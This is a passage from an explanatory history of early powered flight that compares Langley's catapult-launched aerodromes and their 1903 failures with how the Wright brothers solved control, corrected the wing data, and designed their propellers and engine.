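The middle column follows Langley's law at every speed, but the last column follows it only up to about 25 miles per hour, after which flying faster takes more power. The historian Richard Hallion, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Aerodrome Fraud* (2013), puts the limit at about 50 miles per hour and blames the narrow range of speeds that Langley tested. But the limit differs from machine to machine, and the whirling arm could go well past 50, so the drag Langley left out seems the more serious fault.

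Langley was careful about what he had proved. He wrote in 1891 that the remaining obstacles were less in staying up than in steering the machine and landing it safely. He then spent most of the next twelve years on engines, frames and automatic balance.

### The models of 1896

Langley's staff built about a hundred models driven by twisted rubber, and none flew for more than six seconds, according to Monash University's *Samuel Pierpont Langley (1834-1906)*. He considered gunpowder, compressed air, hot water, electricity and carbonic acid gas before settling on steam. He called the machines "aerodromes", from Greek words for running through the air. They had two pairs of wings, one behind the other. A spring catapult launched them from the roof of a houseboat on the Potomac River.

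After several years of failures, Aerodrome No. 5 flew on 6 May 1896. It had a span of nearly 14 feet and a steam engine of about one horsepower, and weighed between 25 and 30 pounds, depending on the account. It climbed in wide circles to between 70 and 100 feet, ran out of steam after a minute and a half, and glided down to the water after covering about 3,300 feet. Alexander Graham Bell watched from a boat and described the flight in *Nature*. A second flight that day covered 2,300 feet. In November, Aerodrome No. 6 flew 4,200 feet at 30 miles per hour, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Langley’s Feat—and Folly*.

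No earlier machine had held itself up for even half a minute, as Langley pointed out in the *Langley Memoir on Mechanical Flight* (Langley and Manly, 1911). In the models, one horsepower carried less than 30 pounds of aeroplane, about a seventh of what he had predicted from his experiments with plates. The engine and boiler weighed 7 pounds per horsepower and made up about a quarter of the total weight.

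The models balanced themselves. Their wings sloped upward to resist rolling, and a Pénaud tail on a spring steadied them in pitch. This worked in calm air when the adjustments were right. In the summer of 1899 Langley's assistants flew both models, No. 5 and No. 6, again, and some flights reached at least 2,000 feet. But No. 5 reared up and fell back towards the houseboat three times before the assistants corrected its balance, and a gust under the tail of No. 6 sent it nose-first into the shallows.

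### The grant and the engine

In 1897 Langley announced that his part of the work was finished and that others could develop flight commercially, but privately he wanted to build a machine that would carry a man. As war with Spain approached, the US government became interested in aerial scouting, and in November 1898 the War Department's Board of Ordnance and Fortification allotted him $25,000, followed by another $25,000 a year later. Langley took no salary for the work and asked for secrecy. The Board's money ran out nearly two years before the last trial, and he paid for the rest from a special Smithsonian fund.

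On the advice of Robert Thurston, Chanute's friend at Cornell, Langley put a young engineer named Charles Manly in charge. The two planned a machine four times as long and as wide as the models, with sixteen times the wing area. It was to weigh 640 pounds: 150 for the pilot, 200 for engines producing a total of 24 horsepower, 40 for fuel and its tanks, and 250 for everything else.

Stephen Balzer, who had built New York's first home-made car, signed a contract in December 1898 to deliver a 12-horsepower engine weighing no more than 100 pounds within eleven weeks. He designed a rotary engine, in which the cylinders spin around a fixed shaft, so they cool themselves and act as a flywheel. In May 1900, more than a year after the deadline, Manly measured its output at 2.83 horsepower, and several weeks of changes raised this only to 4. Balzer nearly bankrupted himself, spending $8,000 to $10,000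 more in wages than his contracts paid. Manufacturers in Europe told Langley and Manly that a 12-horsepower engine would weigh at least 220 pounds.

Manly then took over the engine. He held the cylinders still and let the shaft turn, which made it a radial engine, and cooled it with wet cloths. By September it produced 18.5 horsepower for three or four minutes. He then built a larger, water-cooled version, with steel cylinders a sixteenth of an inch thick around thin cast-iron liners. French builders had told him that such cylinders could not work. He brazed the water jackets himself because he could find no workman both able and willing to do it.

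The new engine was complete in December 1901. It weighed 124 pounds dry and produced 52 horsepower, or 2.4 pounds per horsepower. (The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *The Aerodrome* gives 125 pounds and 53 horsepower.) With flywheels, radiator, ignition, tanks and cooling water, the whole plant weighed 207 pounds, or 4 pounds per horsepower. That is about a quarter of the weight per horsepower that proved light enough for flight in 1903. In 1904 the engine ran at full power for ten hours straight on three occasions.

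This engine made the machine very powerful for its size. The finished Aerodrome weighed roughly 740 pounds, or only 14 pounds per horsepower. But Manly had designed the shafts and bearings for 24 horsepower, and he spent nearly a year replacing the ones that broke.

### Why a larger copy was weaker

Weight grows faster than wing area when a builder enlarges a machine. If every part becomes four times as long, wide and thick, the wings have 16 times the area but the machine weighs 64 times as much. A 30-pound model becomes a 1,920-pound machine, and each square foot of wing carries four times the load.

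Manly knew this rule and discussed it in the Memoir. He kept the weight down to about 16 times the model's, so the wing loading hardly changed, but this made the structure weaker. For example, if a solid, unbraced spar, the main beam of a wing, is made four times as long but only 16 times as heavy, it can be only twice as thick.

| | Model | Exact copy, 4 times the size | Copy held to 16 times the weight |
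|---|---|---|---|
| Wing area | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| Total weight | 1 | 64 | 16 |
| Load per square foot of wing | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Thickness of spar | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Bending stress in spar | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Sag of wing tip, as a share of span | 1 | 4 | 16 |

Hollow spars and wire bracing avoid part of this penalty, and Manly used both. But when he analysed the models in 1898, he found most of their parts under stresses far beyond the point where the metal springs back, and many close to breaking. Tom Crouch, a curator at the National Air and Space Museum, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the main spar of the full-size wing was about as thick as a broom handle. Manly's calculations allowed for the effect of scale on weight, but he had no reliable way to work out the loads in flight. The magazine's statement that Langley did not take scale into account is therefore unfair to Manly.

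Smithsonian Magazine instead attributes the failure to the greater drag of a large machine. This explanation is less convincing because the propellers pulled with 450 pounds or more in the workshop, about 60% of the machine's weight. Thrust falls off with speed, but even half of that would have been enough to keep a machine with a lift-to-drag ratio of about 3 in the air.

The controls were weak too. The pilot had one wheel for the tail, which controlled pitch, and another for a small rudder, which sat in disturbed air behind part of the frame. For roll he had only the upward slope of the wings and whatever he could do by shifting his body in a cramped car. Langley and Manly had considered learning on gliders and adding an engine later. They chose automatic balance instead because it had worked on the models and because a pilot would need a long time to learn to fly without it. As a result,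 Manly, who was to fly the machine, had no flying experience.

The launching method made this worse. The catapult took the machine down 60 feet of track in three seconds and launched it from the roof of a houseboat. Manly could not try a short hop or feel how the controls responded at low speed, and any mistake would put him in the river. He once offered to test the machine from a track on the river bank, using the earlier engine of about 21 horsepower. Langley insisted on launching from the houseboat, at a height of at least 30 feet, with the full 24 horsepower.

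Langley's team tested a quarter-size model with a petrol engine. On 8 August 1903 it flew about 1,000 feet in 27 seconds, and photographs showed its wings perfectly straight. Manly took the flight as proof that the large machine would balance. It was fair evidence for that in still air, but no evidence that wings four times as long would stay straight.

### October and December 1903

Fog on the Potomac ruined the batteries that summer and softened the glue in the hollow wing ribs, which the men repaired with surgical tape. On 7 October, near Widewater, Virginia, Manly ran the engine up to full speed and gave the order to release. He felt a jerk at the end of the track and found the machine diving. He turned the tail as far as it would go, but the machine kept diving and hit the water about 50 yards from the boat. He was unhurt.

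That day he told reporters that the balance had been wrong. The next day, after his men had examined the wreck, Langley blamed the launcher, saying that a pin on the post that braced the front wings had caught in its guide on the launching car and dragged the nose down. There is good evidence for this, as the guide's metal cap had stretched out of shape and photographs show the post bent back by 30 degrees. But the same photographs show the front wings badly twisted, and Air & Space Forces Magazine describes the forward wing as collapsing at launch. Crouch argues that such large wings with such thin spars could not withstand the force of the catapult.

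On 8 December they tried again where the Anacostia River joins the Potomac at Washington. There was ice in the river, it was nearly dark, and the wind was gusting between 12 and 18 miles per hour, but Langley could not afford to keep the crew waiting until spring. This time the machine pitched up until it was vertical, then fell on its back with Manly underneath. He tore himself free of his jacket, which had caught on the frame, and came up under a block of ice before he reached open water.

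Manly again blamed the launch. His foreman had seen the tail drop and drag along the track about ten feet before the end. Major Macomb, the Board's observer, heard a "crashing, rending sound" and saw the rear wings collapse, but could not tell what had started it. Smithsonian Magazine states that the wings snapped in the rush of air.

The two explanations overlap more than Langley's defenders allowed. Manly thought the tail had fallen because some part connecting it to the frame had broken. If so, the December accident was a structural failure that happened to occur on the launching track. He also argued that the frame was strong, since four men had jumped up and down on the middle of it without noticeably bending it. But that tested only the steel frame, and the wings and tail were the parts that gave way. The October snag may well have been bad luck, but a sturdier machine would have had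 a better chance of surviving it.

The engineer Frank Wicks, in an article that Monash University reprints, judges the structure adequate and blames the failure on control, the pilot's inexperience and the catapult. Even a clean launch would have left a novice in gusty air with almost no control of roll. Manly never stopped believing that the machine could fly, and pointed to Louis Blériot, who made short flights in France in 1907 in a machine with the same tandem layout. Those flights support the layout but not the strength of Langley's airframe, because Blériot had built his own. The short hops that Glenn Curtiss made in 1914 in a heavily altered Aerodrome are no better as evidence about the original.

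### Fifty thousand dollars

The press had been hostile for months, partly because Langley kept reporters out of the workshop and off the houseboat. In August 1903 he warned them in a public statement that early trials usually fail. WETA's local history *The Langley Aerodrome* quotes the *New York Times* headline of 8 October, "Flying Machine Fiasco". The *Washington Post* called the machine "a total and admitted failure". A member of the House of Representatives accused Langley of building "castles in the air".

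Macomb reported in January 1904 that a free-flight test was still highly desirable, though he expected a practical machine to take years more work and thousands of dollars. In March the Board declined to pay for the test. In its 1908 report, the Board admitted that it had stopped funding the work largely because of criticism in Congress and elsewhere.

Historians usually estimate that the Wrights spent about $1,000 of their own money up to December 1903, including train fares. Langley's War Department grant alone was fifty times that. The comparison is a little unfair to Langley, since the Wrights did not charge for their own time, while he had to pay mechanics, buy a houseboat and hire tugs. He also paid for the development of an engine that was far better than theirs. Still, most of the gap comes from their different methods. A glider on a sand hill is cheap to build and easy to repair,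 and the pilot learns something from each flight, whereas Langley's method gave him two launches in five years.

The government grant did not cause the worst decisions in Langley's project. He had settled on tandem wings, automatic balance and the catapult before he received any public money, and the Board left the design to him. A rich private backer could have paid for the same machine. Maxim, who paid for much of his own work, also built a huge aeroplane before he had learned to fly. Some people conclude that governments are bad at paying for inventions, but two cases, Langley's and that of Ader, whom the French War Ministry funded, are too few to establish that.

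Public money probably made it harder for Langley to recover from failure. He and Manly had expected to need several launches, but members of Congress treated the first two failures as conclusive. After that, wealthy men offered to pay for further work if they could commercialize it. Langley, who had never patented anything, refused. He died in February 1906 without another trial.

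## The Wrights solve control and correct the wing data, 1899–1902

While Langley's men were building engines and catapults, the Wright brothers, bicycle makers in Dayton, started by working on balance. Wilbur was right that steering was the main problem left to solve, but the brothers lost two seasons because he trusted the published wing data.

Wilbur, born in 1867, and Orville, four years younger, had run a printing business before they opened their bicycle shop. Lilienthal's death in 1896 revived a childhood interest in flight, and in May 1899 Wilbur asked the Smithsonian what he should read. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Experiments of 1899*, the reply included a reading list with Chanute's book on it and four pamphlets, among them work by Lilienthal and Langley.

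A year later, in his first letter to Chanute, Wilbur argued that flight needed "skill rather than machinery", since soaring birds manage without a motor (Wright, 1900, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*). Lilienthal had practised too little, so Wilbur wanted to practise "by the hour instead of by the second". He proposed a 150-foot tower with a counterbalanced rope running from the top to a glider. In a steady wind the glider would hang in one place while the pilot learned to balance it, and the rope would break his fall.

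The brothers also rejected the usual remedy for rolling, which was to slope the wings upward toward the tips. This slope helps level the machine when it slips sideways, but it also lets a gust from the side tip it. Wright (1900), in *Observations on Soaring*, noted that buzzards, which hold their wings in a V, had more trouble in strong winds than hawks, which hold them level. In *The Early History of the Airplane*, the brothers say they decided to build a machine that would not tend to right itself and to leave the balancing to the pilot. They ruled out having him shift his weight because that method was too weak for large wings.

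### Twisting the wings

If one wing meets the air at a larger angle than the other, it lifts more and the machine rolls. Orville first thought of pivoting the outer parts of the wings on long shafts, but Invention & Technology's *The Wright Brothers How They Flew* reports that structural problems stopped him. In July 1899 Wilbur found an easier way to change the wing angles by twisting a cardboard box.

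The box stands for a biplane, with its top and bottom as the two wings. Chanute's glider had a truss that stiffened its wings along their length, and other wires that kept the upper wing from moving forward or backward over the lower one. Wilbur left out these other wires. He could then pull one end of the upper wing forward and push the other back, which twisted both wings in opposite directions at their two ends. This twisting is called wing warping. The frame stayed stiff along the span, where it carried the load.

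Warping needs very little movement. In the 300 kg machine described earlier, a pilot would have to move 45 centimetres sideways to balance 10 per cent more lift on one wing. Twisting one side up and the other down by an average of less than half a degree would do the same. A stronger wind increases the correction as well as the disturbance, because the same air produces both.

Boulton, Lilienthal and Montgomery had related ideas before the Wrights. The brothers tested theirs at once. In August 1899, Wilbur flew a biplane kite with a five-foot span, using cords to warp its wings. Invention & Technology suggests that bicycles had prepared them for the idea, since a bicycle leans into a turn, while other inventors expected to steer a flying machine flat, like a carriage.

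Wilbur's first letter to Chanute still described a tail at the back to control pitch. The 1900 glider instead had a movable horizontal surface in front, now called an elevator. The brothers hoped it would offset the movement of the wings' centre of pressure and help them avoid a dive like the one that had killed Lilienthal.

### 1900: a wing that should have lifted 198 pounds

The brothers used Weather Bureau records to choose Kitty Hawk, on the North Carolina coast, where the wind was often strong and there was soft sand to land on. They had planned a 200-square-foot wing that would hover on a rope in an 18-mile-per-hour wind, but they could not get suitable material and built one of 165 square feet.

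To calculate its lift they used the standard formula, which the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Wright Story* sets out as a product of four terms:

lift = pressure coefficient × wing area × speed² × lift coefficient

The pressure coefficient is the force in pounds on one square foot of flat surface that squarely faces a wind of one mile per hour. Smeaton's accepted figure was 0.005. The lift coefficient is the fraction of that force given in Lilienthal's table, 0.545 at 3 degrees. In a wind of 21 miles per hour,

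0.005 × 165 × 21² × 0.545 = 198 pounds

The glider and its pilot weighed 190 to 197 pounds, depending on the account, so the wing should have been just large enough. But it took a wind of about 25 miles per hour to hold them up, with the wings at nearly 20 degrees. Culick thinks the glider was stalled or close to stalling at that angle.

That ended the plan to practise for hours. The brothers flew the glider mostly as an unmanned kite, working the controls with cords from the ground. Wright (1900), in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, his report on the season, admitted that a pilot could hardly work the elevator and the warping together, so they tested the two separately. On the one day of gliding, two helpers ran beside the machine and pressed down whichever wing tip rose. The brothers therefore tested the elevator in these glides, which totalled about two minutes, but learned little about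 warping.

### 1901: nearly twice the wing

For the next glider the brothers increased the camber to 1 in 12, the shape in Lilienthal's table, and the area to 308 square feet (Culick gives 290). The glider and pilot together weighed 240 pounds. The formula gives 243 pounds of lift at an angle of 3 degrees in a 17-mile-per-hour wind, so the glider should have hovered in a moderate breeze.

On 27 July the glider at first dropped its nose and landed after a few yards. Wilbur lay farther back on each attempt, until he was nearly a foot behind the place he had calculated. The glider then flew just over 300 feet, rising and dipping, and he needed full elevator to control it. Twice that day it climbed until it lost all headway, the position from which Lilienthal's glider used to dive. The front elevator worked as Wilbur wanted. When he turned it fully and moved his body forward, the glider sank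 level to the sand.

The brothers had assumed that the centre of pressure keeps moving forward as the wing's angle to the wind decreases. Two visitors at the camp, Edward Huffaker and George Spratt, had suggested that on an arched wing it reverses and moves backward at small angles. The Wrights tested this by flying the upper wing alone as a kite. In a light wind, the wing flew at a steep angle and its front edge pulled upward on the cord. In a stronger wind, it flew flatter and the upward pull disappeared. In the strongest wind, the front edge pulled hard downward because the centre of pressure had moved behind the centre of gravity.

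Culick suspects that the mistake caused the two stalls. If a gust raised the nose, the air would have pushed it up further. Wilbur would have expected the centre of pressure to move back and push the nose down, so he would have used the elevator to hold it up.

The brothers pulled the ribs down with extra posts and wires until the camber was about 1 in 19. The glider then responded to small movements of the elevator. Wilbur flew it up to 389 feet, and in winds of nearly 27 miles per hour.

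The lift was still very poor. At an angle of 3 degrees, a wind measured at 17 miles per hour would not hold up even the empty glider, which weighed about 100 pounds. Wright put the lift at barely a third of the calculated figure.

Drag was lower than expected. At 13 degrees, the 108-pound glider pulled on its rope with a force of 23 pounds. If the air had pushed at right angles to the wings, as Cayley and Langley assumed for flat ones, the wings alone would have produced more than 24 pounds of drag, and the struts and wires would have added to that. The force on an arched wing must therefore lean forward of the perpendicular, as Lilienthal had claimed and others had doubted.

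Wilbur then tried to turn by warping the wings to bank left. The glider began to turn left but then swung right. On 15 August he wrote in his diary that the upturned wing "seems to fall behind but at first rises". The wing with the larger angle has more drag as well as more lift. It slows down, pulls the nose round towards itself, and may then lose more lift from its lower speed than it gained from its larger angle. Engineers call this swing adverse yaw. It is hard to discover without a pilot in free flight, because a kite's rope resists the swing.

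On the way home Wilbur was discouraged enough to say that people would not fly for fifty years.

### Smeaton's number and Lilienthal's table

The wrong figure had survived partly because it seemed to fit the evidence. When Wilbur began to doubt the formula, Chanute (1901), in *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright*, applied it to a reported glide by a machine of 151 square feet, the size of Lilienthal's:

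0.005 × 151 × 20.13² × 0.79 = 241 pounds

The machine and pilot weighed 220 pounds, so the formula looked about right. With a pressure coefficient of 0.0033, it would have given only 160 pounds of lift, too little to hold them up. Wilbur could not believe the reported glide had been made in still air. He was probably right to doubt it, since a light wind up the slope would have provided the missing lift.

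The brothers tested Lilienthal's table directly by mounting two surfaces on a bicycle wheel that lay flat and turned freely. One was arched and measured a square foot, and the other was a flat plate two thirds as large that squarely faced the wind. The lift on the arched surface pushed the wheel one way, and the pressure on the plate pushed it the other. By Lilienthal's table, they should have balanced with the arched surface at 5 degrees. The natural wind was too unsteady, so the brothers fixed the wheel in front of a bicycle and rode through nearly calm air at 12 to 15 miles per hour. Wright (1901) reported in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, a letter of 6 October, that the arched surface had to be at 18 degrees to balance the plate.

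The wheel could test only Lilienthal's table, because both surfaces met the same wind and Smeaton's coefficient cancels out of the comparison. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission nevertheless says the result meant that either the table or the coefficient was wrong.

A second trial on the wheel revealed Smeaton's error. A flat surface as large as the arched one had to be set at 24 degrees to balance the plate, so the arch was a clear advantage. This surprised Wilbur, because his calculations from Kitty Hawk had made arched wings look hardly better than flat ones. He rechecked them and traced the fault to Smeaton's value of 0.005. Langley, the Weather Bureau and the English engineer W. H. Dines had all measured about two thirds of that, and Wilbur adopted 0.0033. Cayley's measurement of 1809, which converts to about 0.0039, was already much closer to this figure than the standard value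 was.

With the new coefficient, the calculation for 1900 becomes

0.0033 × 165 × 21² × 0.545 = 131 pounds

which is a third less than before and far too little to lift a man. Popular accounts often stop here, but this does not explain everything. By the corrected formula the 1900 glider should still have flown at 3 degrees in a wind of about 25 miles per hour, and in that wind it flew at nearly 20.

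Wilbur's lecture, which he revised before publication, lists other causes. The brothers' wind gauge read nearly 15 per cent too high, and Lilienthal's 0.545 was nearly 50 per cent higher than their own tests indicated. Applying these corrections in turn to the 1901 glider gives:

| Calculation for 308 square feet at 3 degrees, wind gauge reading 17 mph | Lift |
|---|---|
| Smeaton's 0.005 and Lilienthal's 0.545 | 243 lb |
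| Pressure coefficient reduced to 0.0033 | 160 lb |
| Wind speed also corrected | 121 lb |
| Lilienthal's coefficient also reduced | 81 lb |

The last figure is a third of the first, as Wilbur had observed. The close match must be partly luck, because the table leaves out the lift that Wilbur thought was lost by stacking the wings. But Smeaton's number was only one of three errors of roughly similar size.

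Culick says the brothers eventually concluded that Lilienthal's data were very good and that Smeaton's coefficient had misled them. Both accounts can be true, because the brothers' later measurements agreed well with Lilienthal's at 10 degrees and above but less well at smaller angles, and they had designed both gliders to fly at 3 degrees.

### The wind tunnel

The wheel was too crude for small angles, so the brothers moved indoors. They first put a vane in a short trough with a fan that turned 4,000 times a minute. The vane carried two strips, each 1 inch by 3.25 inches, one flat and one arched, and it settled where their lifts balanced. An arched strip with a camber of 1 in 9 had as much lift at 4.75 degrees as a flat strip had at 9.5 degrees.

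In the autumn of 1901 they built a larger tunnel, a wooden box six feet long and 16 inches square with a glass top. Inside were two balances made of hacksaw blades and wire. One compared the lift of a small metal wing with the pressure on flat surfaces in the same airstream. The other measured the ratio of drag to lift. If the fan slowed a little, both forces fell together and the balance hardly moved, which was a great advantage over the spring scales of the English tunnel of 1871. The Wrights did not need Smeaton's coefficient or an exact wind speed to calculate the result. Wilbur expected to measure a wing at every angle up to 30 degrees in half an hour, to within 1 per cent.

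Invention & Technology says the Wrights tried about 200 wing shapes and tested 38 of them in detail over three weeks. The brothers themselves reported tabulating measurements for nearly 50 shapes, at angles from 0 to 45 degrees in steps of 2.5 degrees.

One unexpected result was that a square plate met more pressure at 30 degrees than at 45, which contradicted every earlier measurement. The brothers checked this with a weathervane made of two flat plates set 80 degrees apart. If they were right, the vane could not point steadily into the wind with each plate at 40 degrees, because any small swing would put more pressure on the plate at the smaller angle and push the vane further round. As they predicted, the vane swung until the plates stood at about 30 and 50 degrees.

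The findings on camber and proportions mattered most for the design of a glider. Lift was greatest with a camber of about 1 in 9, but a flatter strip, with a camber of 1 in 16, did nearly as well. Long, narrow surfaces lifted more than short, broad ones of the same area, as Wenham had argued in 1866. Two wings, one above the other, lifted less for their drag than either did alone, but the brothers kept the biplane because they needed its truss for strength and for warping.

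### 1902: the rudder

The third glider had almost the same area as the second but a very different shape.

| Glider | Area | Each wing | Camber | Weight with pilot | Predicted lift | Lift found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 165 sq ft | 17 by 5 ft | 1 in 22 or 23 | 190–197 lb | 198 lb at 3° in 21 mph | Weight carried at nearly 20° in 25 mph |
| 1901 | 308 sq ft | 22 by 7 ft | 1 in 12, then about 1 in 19 | 240 lb | 243 lb at 3° in 17 mph | Under 100 lb |
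| 1902 | 305 sq ft | 32 by 5 ft | 1 in 24 to 1 in 30 | 257 lb | From the tunnel tables | In line with the tables |

Wilbur expected the 1902 glider to descend at about 7 degrees, compared with nearly 10 the year before. This would raise the lift-to-drag ratio from about 6 to about 8.

The brothers added two fixed vertical fins at the back to counter adverse yaw. When the nose began to swing, the air would strike the fins from one side and push the tail back into line. They started flying on 19 September and soon found that, as they glided down a slope into the wind, side gusts kept pushing the uphill wing towards the sand. They re-rigged the wings to droop four inches at the tips, which made the glider steadier in gusts but more likely to tighten a turn. On 23 September it reared up, stalled and crashed with Orville aboard, but he was unhurt.

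The fixed fins could also make a turn worse. When the glider banked, it slid towards its low wing. The air then struck the fins from that side and turned the nose further into the turn, which slowed the low wing. If the pilot tried to raise that wing by warping, its larger angle added drag, which slowed it more and could make it sink. Its tip then dug into the sand and the glider pivoted round it, which the brothers called "well digging".

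Orville suggested making the vertical tail movable so that the pilot could turn it to cancel the extra drag of whichever wing he was raising. The brothers replaced the two fins with a single movable rudder. The pilot already worked the elevator with his hands and the warping with a cradle he slid sideways with his hips. Wilbur did not want to give him a third control, so he connected the rudder to the warping wires. When the pilot moved his hips to the left, the right wing's angle increased, the left wing's decreased, and the rudder swung to stop the nose from turning right.

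The pilot could now control pitch, roll and yaw with surfaces that acted on the air. He had only two controls for the three axes, because he could not move the rudder without warping the wings, but the arrangement was still a good one. Culick reports that modern test pilots who flew a simulation of the 1903 aeroplane found it nearly unflyable with a fixed rudder and thought independent controls would overload the pilot.

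With the new rudder, the brothers made about 375 glides in six days, the longest of 622 feet. They counted nearly 1,000 for the season, some against winds of 36 miles per hour. They made only gentle turns, never a full circle, and rarely flew higher than the glider's wingspan. Culick estimates that the two together did less than six hours of gliding from 1900 to the end of 1903, hardly more than Lilienthal's five. So they never got the hours of practice Wilbur had set out to get. They learned more from each glide because they had stronger controls, could measure what had gone wrong, and changed the machine accordingly.

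### Unstable by accident

The brothers had chosen a machine that would not right itself, but they had not meant to build one that would tend to pitch away from level flight. Culick finds no evidence that they intended this instability in pitch, and he thinks they could not have understood it properly because they never wrote down the equation for the turning effects on the machine. They tried to keep the wings' centre of pressure over the centre of gravity and treated the elevator as a control that carried no load in steady flight.

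The modern rule for stability compares the centre of gravity with the neutral point, the place where the extra lift acts when the whole machine's angle of attack increases. If the centre of gravity is ahead of the neutral point, the extra lift pushes the nose back down and the machine is stable; if it is behind, the lift pushes the nose further up. A tail moves the neutral point backward, and an elevator in front moves it forward. A machine with a front elevator can still be stable if its weight is far enough forward, but the Wrights' pilot lay among the wings, which were also the heaviest part of the structure.

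The Wrights twice came across evidence that their glider could be made more stable. In 1900 they flew it backward as a kite, with the elevator behind the wings, and found it much steadier. They kept the elevator in front because they feared a dive like Lilienthal's more than they disliked constant correction. In 1901 the wires that flattened the ribs also curled the rear edge of the wing slightly upward, which reduced the air's tendency to turn the nose down. Engineers have since tested a full-size replica of that glider in a NASA wind tunnel and found that a pilot could trim it to fly stably over a useful range of speeds. The Wrights noticed how much better it flew, but attributed this to the movement of the centre of pressure. They could not have found the mistake in their own wind tunnel, because they measured lift and drag there but not the turning effect of the air on a wing.

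The 1902 glider was light, with fairly flat wings and its pilot well forward, and was at worst mildly unstable. Rick Young, who has built and flown replicas, told Culick that its behaviour in pitch was "not much different from riding a bicycle".

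## From glider to powered aeroplane, 1903–1905

The 1902 glider's performance was consistent with the wind tunnel tables, so the Wrights could calculate how much power an aeroplane would need before they built it. Their first design was for a machine weighing 600 pounds with its pilot, powered by an eight-horsepower engine.

### Ninety pounds of thrust

With the brothers' corrected pressure coefficient, 0.0033, the pressure at 24 miles per hour on a flat surface of 510 square feet, the wing area of the finished machine, is

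0.0033 × 510 × 24² = 969 pounds

To carry 600 pounds at that speed, the wings need a lift coefficient of 600 ÷ 969, or 0.62. The brothers could use the tables to find the angle at which a wing reaches this value and its drag at that angle. The pilot, struts and wires add more drag.

A forum post, *The much celebrated 66% efficiency of the 1903 propellers not confirmed*, quotes the result from a notebook entry of 6 March 1903. The brothers needed 90 pounds of thrust at 24 miles per hour and expected 8.73 horsepower from the engine:

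useful power = 90 lb × 35.2 ft/s = 3,168 foot-pounds per second = 5.76 horsepower

propeller efficiency = 5.76 ÷ 8.73 = 66%

In *The Early History of the Airplane*, the Wright brothers say their first propellers achieved 66% efficiency. The post objects that this figure was only a requirement, and the calculation did come before any flight. But when the engineers Robert Ash, Colin Britcher and Kenneth Hyde later tested the design in a wind tunnel, they found an efficiency slightly above 75% at the speed of the longest flight of 1903.

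### The propeller as a wing

Ships had used screw propellers for a century, but the Wrights found that marine engineers had only rules drawn from experience, which did not help with a propeller for air. They decided to treat each blade as a wing that travels in a spiral.

Each part of a propeller blade moves sideways as the propeller turns and forwards with the machine, and the two speeds together determine the direction from which it meets the air. On the longest flight of 1903, the machine moved through the air at about 45 feet per second and the propellers turned about 379 times a minute. The blade tip, 4¼ feet from the hub, moved sideways at 169 feet per second, so it met the air at about 15 degrees to the plane in which it turned. Two feet from the hub, the sideways speed was 79 feet per second and the angle was 30 degrees. A blade must therefore twist to keep a good angle of attack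 along its whole length. Once the twist is chosen, the tunnel tables give the force on each part.

A propeller drives air backwards, which changes the speed and angle at which the blades meet it, so thrust and airflow depend on each other. The brothers argued about this for months, and sometimes each persuaded the other, so they switched sides and still disagreed.

Other experimenters had judged propellers by their pull on a stationary machine. Wright told Chanute in June 1903 that this pull had nothing to do with efficiency in an aeroplane. A propeller does no useful work on a stationary machine, however hard it pulls.

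The brothers used two propellers, each 8½ feet across, because two could push on more air than one. (Wenham had argued for long wings on the same principle.) They glued three layers of spruce together and shaped the blades with a hatchet and drawknife. Chains from the engine turned the propellers in opposite directions, so that their gyroscopic effects cancelled out.

The Wrights reckoned that their propellers' 66% efficiency was about a third better than Maxim or Langley had achieved, which would put the earlier propellers at about 50%. Maxim's own figures imply 59%, so the improvement over his was probably smaller than the Wrights thought, though still worthwhile. Lienhard, an engineer at the University of Houston, says that Maxim's and Langley's propellers were primitive triangles that flared outwards, and that the Wrights' design was close to the best possible for its low speed.

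### Taylor's engine

The brothers asked several manufacturers for an engine of eight horsepower weighing no more than 200 pounds. Most were too busy. One offered a 135-pound motor with a French rating of eight horsepower, but it had a single small cylinder and the Wrights did not believe the rating. American engine builders thought French motors gave little more than half their advertised power.

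The Wright brothers designed their own engine, and their mechanic, Charles Taylor, did the machine work. It had four cylinders, each 4 inches across with a 4-inch stroke. A single aluminium casting formed the crankcase and the water jackets, which saved many parts. An open-ended can took the place of an ordinary carburettor. Petrol ran into it from a small tank and evaporated on the hot wall of the crankcase. Invention & Technology reports that the casting broke during tests in February 1903, and the replacement arrived only in April.

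The engine gave 16 horsepower for a few seconds and 12 after a minute. Hobbs, in *The Wright Brothers' Engines and Their Design*, considers 12 the most realistic figure because it comes from a check of the power needed to turn the propellers. Water cooled only part of the cylinder heads, and hot heads reduce an engine's power. With its magneto, the engine weighed 179 pounds, or 15 pounds per horsepower, compared with 2.4 pounds per horsepower for the engine Manly built for Langley. Orville later admitted that an engine of this size should have given more than twice the power.

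The Wrights could manage with it because their machine needed so little. One horsepower is 375 pounds of thrust at one mile per hour, so

weight carried per horsepower = 375 × lift-to-drag ratio × efficiency ÷ speed in miles per hour

where efficiency includes the loss in the chains. Maxim's figures allow a direct comparison:

| | Maxim, 1894 | The Wrights, 1903 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed through the air | 40 mph | 31 mph |
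| Lift-to-drag ratio | 5 | About 8 |
| Engine power that became useful thrust | 59% | 63% |
| Weight carried per horsepower | 27.5 lb | 62.5 lb |
| Weight of power plant per horsepower | 6.2 lb | 15 lb |
| Left for everything else, per horsepower | 21 lb | 47 lb |

The Wrights' engine was more than twice as heavy for its power as Maxim's steam plant, yet each horsepower carried more than twice as much weight beyond that of the power plant itself. Most of the gain came from the airframe and the lower speed. The lift-to-drag ratio of 8 is an inference that assumes 12 horsepower, propellers that were 66% efficient and a 5% loss in the chains. If the propellers were 75% efficient, the ratio falls to about 7.

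### Trouble with the shafts

The extra four horsepower allowed the brothers to strengthen the machine, and its weight rose to about 750 pounds. The aeroplane was a larger version of the 1902 glider, with a span of just over 40 feet. The pilot lay to the left of centre with the engine on his right, where it would not fall on him in a crash.

The Wrights reached Kitty Hawk on 25 September 1903. Chanute visited and warned them that machinery usually lost about 20% of its power in transmission. They had allowed for 5%, so if he was right they would lose another 1.8 of their 12 horsepower. To check, they hung one of the chains over a sprocket with bags of sand on each side, measured how much extra sand it took to raise the other side, and found a loss of 5%.

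The propeller shafts were harder to fix. They were steel tubes, strong enough for a steady load but too stiff to absorb the jolts when the engine ran unevenly, and one cracked on 28 November. Orville went home to make solid shafts, which were thinner and springier, and returned on 11 December, three days after Langley's second failure.

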